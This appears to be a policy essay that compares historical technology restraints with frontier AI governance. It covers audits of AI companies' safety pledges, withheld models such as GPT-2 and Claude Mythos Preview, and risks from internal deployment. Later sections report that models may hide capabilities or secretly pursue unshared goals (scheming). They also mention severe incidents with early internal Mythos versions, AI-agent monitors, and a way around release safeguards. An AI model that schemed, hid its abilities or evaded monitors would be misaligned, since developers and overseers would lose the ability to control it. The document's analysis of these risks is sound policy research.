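Soviet defectors said their superiors assumed the Americans were cheating as well. If so, the two countries were in something like an assurance game, and inspections might have helped. If Soviet leaders wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, inspections could have exposed the programme but might not have ended it. The evidence does not show which was true. Either way, the Soviet Union signed a strict rule and then expanded the prohibited work for well over a decade.

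### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that future generations inherit the change. It became much easier after 2012, when researchers showed that CRISPR, a bacterial system, could cut DNA at a chosen place. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

That December, American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington, with Baltimore as chair of the organising committee. In their statement, the organisers supported laboratory research, including research on embryos, but called clinical use irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that a proposed use was appropriate. This rule came three years before the first births, but the organisers could not enforce it.

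In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. He had worked mostly in secret, and Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics review. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none made the plans public.

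He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China's 2003 rules had already prohibited implanting edited embryos, but they carried weak penalties. In 2021 China made it a specific crime. The summit statement had helped scientists condemn him quickly and almost unanimously, but it was the Chinese state that imprisoned him.

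By late 2025 nobody had announced another such birth. He Jiankui's imprisonment probably deterred some people, but there was also little reason to follow him. Editing still caused unintended changes in embryos, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by screening embryos instead. In the United States, spending laws had prevented the drug regulator from considering a trial since 2015. But commercial interest was growing. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. If the method becomes safe enough to sell, the restraint will face a more serious test.

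### Altered H5N1 influenza

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each announced that they had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research. Its supporters hope to recognise dangerous mutations before they appear in nature, while critics fear that the altered virus could escape.

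In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to suspend these experiments for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to a year. The pause came after the first dangerous result, but unlike the genome-editing statement, it stopped research. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they asked laboratories that depended on US funding to wait for the government's new rules.

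These researchers gave up a year of work in their own field, which is more than the Asilomar participants did. But they had strong reasons to, because a federal advisory board had asked them not to publish details of the experiments, and public alarm made stricter government rules likely. The pause also lasted only as long as the signatories wanted. Both teams published their results in 2012.

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and H5N1 at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said that this halted 21 projects and that NIH later exempted 10. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with reviews of individual proposals. By early 2019 it had approved new work in both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories.

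The rules became much stricter after the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and asked for a new policy within 120 days. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that the White House missed the deadline. The policy came out on 20 July 2026.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that would, for example, make an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. A proposal that might fall under the ban needs review by an independent body. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026),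 called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

The policy still works mainly through funding. According to the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations, including privately funded work, would take a new law. It allows purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern is involved. A White House group will monitor work that combines biology and AI.

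Microbiologists have objected to the policy's breadth. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes their professional society, which fears the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Even some supporters of tighter rules find the wording vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Agencies planned to implement the policy in mid-November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects it has flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until its detailed requirements exist.

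The dispute over whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory probably did more to produce the ban than the scientists' pause in 2012, although the ban formally replaces policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Those policies supplied definitions and review procedures that officials could reuse once politicians wanted a stricter rule.

One part of the policy came before the capability it covers, which is the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such microbes might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and thought that making one was at least ten years away. The American rule followed in less than two years, when few laboratories and almost no companies stood to lose from it.

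### How the cases compare with frontier AI

| Technology | When the rule came | What it restricted | Who enforced it | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A year after the first experiments, before any product | Research methods | NIH, through funding | Rapid growth, with some changes of method | Low risks, fear of legislation |
| Blinding lasers | Just before sale | Use and transfer | Member states, without inspections | Two weapons withdrawn, other laser work continued | Little military value |
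| Biological weapons | After early weapons, before engineered ones | Development, production and possession | No inspectors | A large secret Soviet programme | The US had already given up its weapons |
| Heritable genome editing | Three years before the first births | Clinical use | National law | Three known births, then none announced by late 2025 | Unsafe technique, embryo screening |
| Altered H5N1 | After the first experiments | Research | Scientists, then funders | Repeated pauses and a funding ban | Laboratory accidents, Covid-19 |

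AI has only a few frontier developers, which makes it look easier to govern than most of these technologies. Hundreds of laboratories were soon able to work with recombinant DNA, but many of them depended on one public funder, which could attach conditions to its grants. Frontier developers raise most of their money from investors and customers, so a government that wants similar influence would have to use purchasing rules, export controls or legislation.

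The high cost of training a frontier model also makes restraint easier at first. He Jiankui needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment, but a lone scientist cannot defy the leading AI companies in the same way, because training a frontier model takes far too many chips. This barrier weakens as a capability becomes cheaper, and it disappears once people can download a model's weights.

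Commercial return is the most important difference. Blinding lasers, ferret-transmissible flu and edited babies earned almost nothing when the rules appeared. Recombinant DNA had no products in 1975 but soon had very valuable ones, which makes it the closest of the five cases to AI. Recombinant DNA scientists and companies accepted rules about how to do the work, found ways around the inconvenient ones and kept developing the technology. AI companies already had large revenues when they wrote their first safety frameworks, so they had more to lose by stopping than biologists did in 1974.

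Research on microbes, like frontier AI development, can also be dangerous before anything is released. *Trust in Science* explains that research was difficult to separate from use at Asilomar, because anyone who makes a modified microbe to study its dangers already creates a risk that it will escape. The same is true of an AI model that can act on outside computers while its developer is still testing it. A rule that takes effect only at release, as the genome-editing statement did only at clinical use, would miss this risk. The Asilomar approach of containing the experiment and weakening the organism fits better, and a developer could apply it by isolating test systems and removing dangerous knowledge from training data. But these safeguards may be harder to check in AI, because a model may hide what it can do, whereas biologists could test whether a weakened strain survived outside the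 laboratory.

Compliance with AI rules is only partly visible from outside. A large data centre is harder to hide than a fermenter because it needs a great deal of electricity and equipment from a few suppliers. But outsiders cannot tell whether a training run breaks a promise, much as a Soviet weapons plant could pass for a vaccine factory. Other governments learned what Biopreparat was doing mainly from people who had worked there. Embedded evaluators could provide that kind of knowledge about AI without anyone having to defect, if they can see internal models and report what they find.

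## Audits of what AI companies promised and did

Few outsiders can see inside AI companies, so they mostly judge whether the companies keep their promises from what the companies publish. Researchers have used these documents to score how much companies promised and how well they kept those promises.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. There was no penalty for breaking them, and the White House set up no system to monitor them.

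Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague commitments were one of the main reasons for disagreement.

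| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark AI-made audio and images, or record their origin | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders red-team models | 3 | 35% |
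| Use AI for society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 23% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent, or 52 in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025.

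The average for weight security is lower in the abstract, at 17 percent with 11 companies at zero, because the abstract's figures count Palantir as zero. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models.

### One indicator from promise to score

In the commitment on weights, companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program" to identify employees who might steal or leak a model. The programme was to match the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. To get the point, a company had to have such a programme for its models or AI services.

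Anthropic was the only company to earn the point, because its scaling policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme. Palantir got the point by default. Meta got zero because it had only said that it intended to create a programme, and OpenAI got zero because Wang and colleagues found no evidence of one. Salesforce also got zero because, although it sells insider threat detection to customers, it did not say clearly that it protects its own AI systems this way.

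Anthropic received its point for describing a programme, which does not show that the programme would catch a thief. A score of zero is even harder to interpret, because a company with a good programme has reason to keep the details secret. A company that already protected its models as carefully as its other trade secrets could also keep this promise without changing anything.

### How silence affects the scores

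Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The audit still gave companies no credit on the other seven for work they did not disclose, so it measures what they disclosed rather than everything they did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider it fair because the pledges were so public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. This scoring method also gives companies a reason to publish more. But it lowers scores most where secrecy is legitimate, as in the security of model weights, and it penalises incomplete descriptions. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it did not show that they covered the required risks.

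The researchers may also have scored some companies on promises they did not make. The first seven signatories made commitments only for models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other best models available at the time. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that the pledge may not have covered.

Other scoring choices raise the scores. Eight companies got full marks for watermarking because their flagship models produced no audio or images. In total, companies earned 36 of their 256 points for promises that did not apply to them. Excluding those, they met about 50 percent of the indicators. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for external red-teaming by taking part in the same red-teaming challenge, although they had committed to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed"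 regime.

In 2024, MIT Technology Review avoided part of the silence problem by asking the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found action on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The audit's results were similar, so silence probably doesn't explain all the low scores.

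### What the safety frameworks promise

A company may keep all its promises only because it promised very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined how much companies had committed to. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

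Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most could improve greatly by copying their competitors.

These low scores partly reflect a strict standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a new field. Siméon Campos, one of the co-authors, had criticised scaling policies in 2023 and helped write the framework that the criteria follow. A more lenient reviewer would give the companies higher marks but would still find the same vague wording.

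Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. All of them scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often define thresholds with words like "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Several judge risk relative to what competitors are doing. It is often unclear who makes the final decision. As a result, outsiders can't predict what a company will do when a model reaches a threshold, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether it kept its promise.

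METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve included safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updating the framework. Only six had conditions for halting both deployment and development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had them only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere had none.

Some of the eight companies with conditions for halting development may not have firmly promised to stop, because METR counts vague conditions as well as firm ones. Meta firmly promised that it "will stop development" if it cannot reduce a critical risk, but its framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Only six of the twelve frameworks covered AI that can automate AI research, the capability most likely to speed up frontier development.

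### The scorecards of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for its preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

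Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. But all except xAI also weakened or dropped their most expensive promise, which was to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold.

The index also shows that testing can miss internal deployment. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The other companies did not disclose how their external testing related to internal use, so OpenAI's practice may not be worse than theirs.

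The grades depend heavily on the experts' judgement, since each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute also has strong views on AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. This measures agreement with a policy rather than how safely the company works.

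Like the White House audit, the index relies mainly on public documents, though five companies also answered a survey. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Almost three years after the first companies promised to protect their weights, outsiders still had little means of checking whether they were doing so.

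Testing the models directly reduces reliance on company documents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Such tests can show that a finished model is unsafe, but not whether its developer broke a promise while training it. Auditors with access to internal records might be able to tell whether it did. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

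### Whether the promises changed anything

An audit compares what a company did with what it promised, not with what it would have done without the promise. Some of the points in the White House audit clearly do not show that the pledge influenced the company. Meta got points for AI education and climate work for programmes it had announced in 2022, the year before the pledge. Salesforce got its point for protecting children for its role in a task force, and the evidence of that role dates from 2019.

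The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, which would make the gap a selection effect. Signing earlier is a weaker explanation, because both groups had more than 15 months to act before the audit.

OpenAI and Anthropic's actions after signing are better evidence of influence. In 2024 both agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their new models before and after release. This was consistent with their promise to share information with governments, and may have partly resulted from it. But the other 14 companies had made the same promise, and the researchers found no comparable arrangement at any of them, so the promise was probably not enough by itself.

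Even this example is about testing models, not deciding what to train. None of the 30 indicators covers when a company trained a model, how large it was or which capabilities the company wanted it to have. A company could score 100 percent and still train the same models it would have trained anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report how they carry out their commitments, partly to clarify whether they changed their behaviour. These reports would be more convincing if the companies also released the plans they had before signing.

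### Cheap promises and expensive ones

Promises that are easy to keep are weak tests of influence, so it helps to separate them from those that could delay a product or slow development. Nobody has measured how burdensome each promise is, and the table gives rough judgements. The figures for the first six promises come from the White House audit.

| Promise | Likely cost to the developer | Fulfilment on public evidence |
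|---|---|---|
| Describe what the model can do | None, since this also advertises the model | 16 of 16 companies |
| Join a forum on safety standards | Very low | 16 of 16 |
| Publish tests for severe dangers | Staff time and possible bad publicity | 5 of 16 |
| Red-team every risk on the White House list | Many kinds of expert, perhaps a later launch | 2 of 16 |
| Share non-public safety information with government | Less secrecy | 2 of 16 |
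| Give safety teams enough resources and authority | Money, perhaps a later launch | 2 of 16 |
| Pause development if safeguards are inadequate | Slower development and possible loss of a lead | No score; four companies had weakened or dropped the promise by mid-2026 |

Companies kept easy promises much more often than hard ones, but part of the difference may be because they didn't disclose everything they did. A company can share information with a government, or give a safety team real power, without telling the public.

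The two promises about publishing avoid this problem, because a company that publishes nothing has not kept them. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but only five published safety tests for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. The commitment let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose, and some models may have been too weak to need such tests. Still, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia published other safety results for their models but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Companies were therefore much more willing to publish information that helped sell a model than information that might count against it.

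Promises to slow development have no comparable score. A promise to pause can be tested only when a model reaches the threshold before its safeguards are ready, and outsiders may not know this has happened if the company hasn't released the model. For now, the main evidence from these audits is that four leading companies weakened their promises as models became more capable, as one would expect if companies loosen voluntary rules that become burdensome. But the audits compare the wording of promises, and a company that has weakened its promise may still hold back a model or delay training.

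## AI models that were held back from release

Developers usually sacrifice more by withholding a finished model than by publishing a safety framework, so withholding is a better test of whether release practices affect development. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, though it wasn't sure the model needed them.

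### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI at first withheld the full model altogether and switched to a "staged release" in May. Some AI researchers thought withholding it was a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt.

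The public got the full GPT-2 model nine months late, but other developers did not have to wait for it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size copy. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published one. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that larger models had come out since August. It had finished the staged release anyway to give developers of future models a "test case".

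Delaying GPT-2 cost OpenAI little, because it was giving the model away. The delay also gave researchers time to study the risks. When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so releasing the full model added little danger from more credible text. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November. The staged release may have prevented misuse, but the small difference in credibility and the existence of copies suggest that the model was not very dangerous.

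Several developers copied the practice. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted staged releases. AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it described as the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and the Allen Institute team's model. This is a clear example of a deployment precedent because one company cited the release decisions of others.

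But the precedent affected only what developers published, and they kept training larger models. By August, NVIDIA had trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the model OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI went on to train GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

Later releases kept part of the GPT-2 procedure. OpenAI had let four research organisations study the full model before its release, and developers still give outside testers early access. OpenAI also published a model card, a short description of the model's limits and biases, which resembles today's much longer system cards. OpenAI had less need to release smaller versions first once it offered GPT-3 through its own servers, because it could then widen or withdraw access to a single model.

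### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's scaling policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said when it released Opus 4 that the policy required stronger safeguards for any model that reached the threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it.

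Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to such weapons. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed level 3 safeguards, so it applied them while continuing its tests. It said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

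Anthropic had started preparing earlier. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Sonnet 3.7 was below the threshold but had improved on some biological tests, so after its launch the company decided to have the stronger safeguards ready for its next frontier model. Karnofsky predicted this kind of advance planning. This account of the decision is Anthropic's own, and the company might have built the safeguards without the policy, but their timing and name come from the policy.

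One safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that read users' requests and Opus 4's answers in real time and blocked some information about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company began limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are such large files, this limit would slow down a thief copying them and make it hard to avoid being noticed.

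Anthropic reported no delay to the launch. It described the extra computation the classifiers needed as "moderate" and expected them to block some legitimate requests, but it gave no dollar figure for either. The other companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 may have been copying Anthropic, or their models may have reached the same level of ability at about the same time.

The classifiers filter what users can get from the model without changing its underlying abilities, so Anthropic could keep training as before. The security controls affect development more, because they also protect models that the company has not released.

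### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely inside the company on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote programs to exploit some of them. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available and would give it to selected organisations to help them secure their software.

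In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called the model the first since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether. He thought the reasons were very different, because OpenAI did not know in 2019 what GPT-2 might do, while Anthropic could point to specific flaws that attackers could have exploited.

Anthropic's system card states that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the company's scaling policy. The most prominent case of a company holding back a model was therefore a judgement by its managers, who could have released it without breaking a written commitment. The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up sales for safety, but it is weak evidence that frontier safety frameworks make developers do so.

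Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. By 2 June 2026, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing*, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Checking and repairing the flaws had become the main difficulty. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the restricted release gave defenders a temporary head start.

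In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. One week later, on 9 June, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had initially considered such a model too dangerous to release.

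The two announcements are hard to reconcile, and nobody reading the first could have predicted the second. Anthropic must have been close to finishing the safeguards on 2 June, since it later said that it and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them in the weeks before launch. It may have decided that they were good enough, though less robust than it wanted.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when a user asks Fable 5 about certain topics in hacking, biology or chemistry, safeguards pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic released the same underlying model, with some of these safeguards removed, to a small group of security organisations as Claude Mythos 5. According to the two models' system card, Anthropic found Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking, while Fable 5 with its safeguards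 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. So in the nine weeks between the announcement of Glasswing and Fable 5's general release, Anthropic changed the safeguards around its models but did not make the underlying models less capable.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both new models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled them for every customer to make sure it complied. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way around the safeguards, and argued that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The order showed how quickly a government could force a company to reverse a release decision that the government disliked.

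Restricted release became a regular practice at Anthropic. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a programme that offers security professionals three levels of access and will also cover new models. Axios reported in June that OpenAI had a similar system for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, but both companies faced the same danger and had the same reason to keep security customers.

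Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised Anthropic's restraint but warned that little would compel the next developer to repeat it. The group cited GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model that reached the company's own "high" risk level for hacking. Critics alleged that OpenAI released the model without some of the safeguards that level required.

### Internal use while the public waited

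Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview or its early versions for 15 weeks before the public could use a model of the same class. The company held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use for the first time, because it was worried about damage to its own systems. The review looked for signs that the model might act against its developers' intentions.

The review missed important problems. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic had found it hard to test in advance how the model would behave on long tasks with network access. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early internal versions, and the company considered the final version greatly improved. Restricting release therefore protected outsiders from misuse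 but left Anthropic's own systems exposed to the versions that behaved worst.

Internal use also helped research. In March, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a separate test, Mythos Preview sped up code for training a small AI model by a factor of about 52, compared with about 3 for Opus 4 a year earlier. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

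In the system card, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's unusually large improvement over its predecessors to factors other than AI assistance with research. It also concluded that the model could not compress two years of progress into one, the threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### The argument that release rules miss the most important stage

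Stix and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research in 2025, argued that internal deployment was becoming a main source of both benefits and risks from frontier AI. A developer has its best model before any customer does and can use it for AI research, where skilled people are scarce and expensive. In their account, better models then speed up work on the next ones, which lets the leading company increase its lead.

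From this they infer that companies may release less over time. If a model's main value is its contribution to research, selling it brings in relatively little and shows competitors what the company can do. Stix and colleagues thought that developers might only ever use some of their most capable systems internally. Those systems could have wider permissions and fewer safeguards than public ones, and outsiders would be unable to examine them.

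Using unreleased models inside a company creates two dangers that a rule applying only at release would not prevent. First, a model may secretly pursue goals its developers do not share, which researchers call scheming. If staff use such a model to build or test its successors, it could gain access to more and more of the company's systems before anyone notices. Second, a company could accelerate its research in secret until it has enough power to disrupt democratic institutions.

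Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use, limit which employees can use a system and for what, and set up bodies to oversee internal deployment. They also want companies to share information about internal systems with government agencies and plan jointly for emergencies. They reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to mean more than public release. Regulators already restrict what companies do with dangerous microbes, new chemicals and pesticides before sale.

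Mythos Preview fits the first part of the argument well, because it was useful for Anthropic's internal research but the company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic's 24-hour review was a small step towards the testing that Stix and colleagues recommend. The government's June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which shows that officials were willing to use existing powers to restrict access inside a company.

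The prediction that companies will release less has not come true at Anthropic so far. Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class within months, and by October it was offering its most capable models to security teams that passed its checks. The company still needs revenue from customers. But the prediction was about more advanced systems, and a company has more reason to keep a model internal as the model does more of the research.

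### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed reporting regularly on AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported the main result, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise.

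The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it was automated.

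Using Claude to rate Claude's contribution is a weakness, because both models could make the same mistakes. The share of tasks is also a poor measure of speed. If the 26 percent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

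Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had reached a higher figure in July. He started from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before, and assumed that the code was still as good. On standard economic assumptions, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

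Both estimates could be right. If researchers become twice as productive but have the same computing power for experiments, progress will be less than twice as fast. How quickly the company can get chips will then matter more than how quickly its staff can write code.

Independent checks are also difficult because evaluators can see inside a company and still be unable to show the public why they reached their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually deep access to the company and could publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

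Oversight figures suggest how large internal deployment has become. In August, Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or more than 20,000. Other monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed roughly the 50 most urgent. A release rule does not cover any of this activity, which continues whether or not the model is for sale.

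### Whether lost sales slow development

Supporters of release rules can reply that developers need money to train models. A company that cannot sell its best model earns less and may find it harder to raise money from investors, so it can buy fewer chips. A limit on release would then slow development even if it did not regulate training, much as the Clean Air Act changed engineering by limiting which cars could be sold.

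The mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of its size. Anthropic says it gave away up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations through Project Glasswing. The $100 million is presumably based on customer prices, so providing the service probably cost less. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the sales it lost by withholding the model.

A restricted model can also earn money. After using their free credits, Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 at launch, so the restricted model was two and a half times as expensive, though far fewer organisations could buy it.

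The revenue a company loses by delaying a new model depends on the extra sales the model would bring, because most customers keep paying for older ones in the meantime. A nine-week delay costs about 1.7 percent of a year's revenue if the new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, and about 8.7 percent if it would raise revenue by 50 percent. These percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that a delay as short as the one for Mythos Preview would slow training very little unless the new model was an extraordinary commercial success.

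Longer delays would cost more, especially if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there. Safeguards can also keep costing money after release. Anthropic said that keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks on the safeguards had "real costs". Many users also complained that the safeguards blocked too much.

A developer that withholds a model loses sales, but it can use the chips that would have served customers for research, and its staff can use the model to build the next one. Over a few weeks, these benefits could exceed the lost sales, in which case restricting the release would speed up the developer's work. A limit on internal use would reduce the benefits, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November is a modest example of such a limit.

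## Pledges revised under competition and training delayed in 2026

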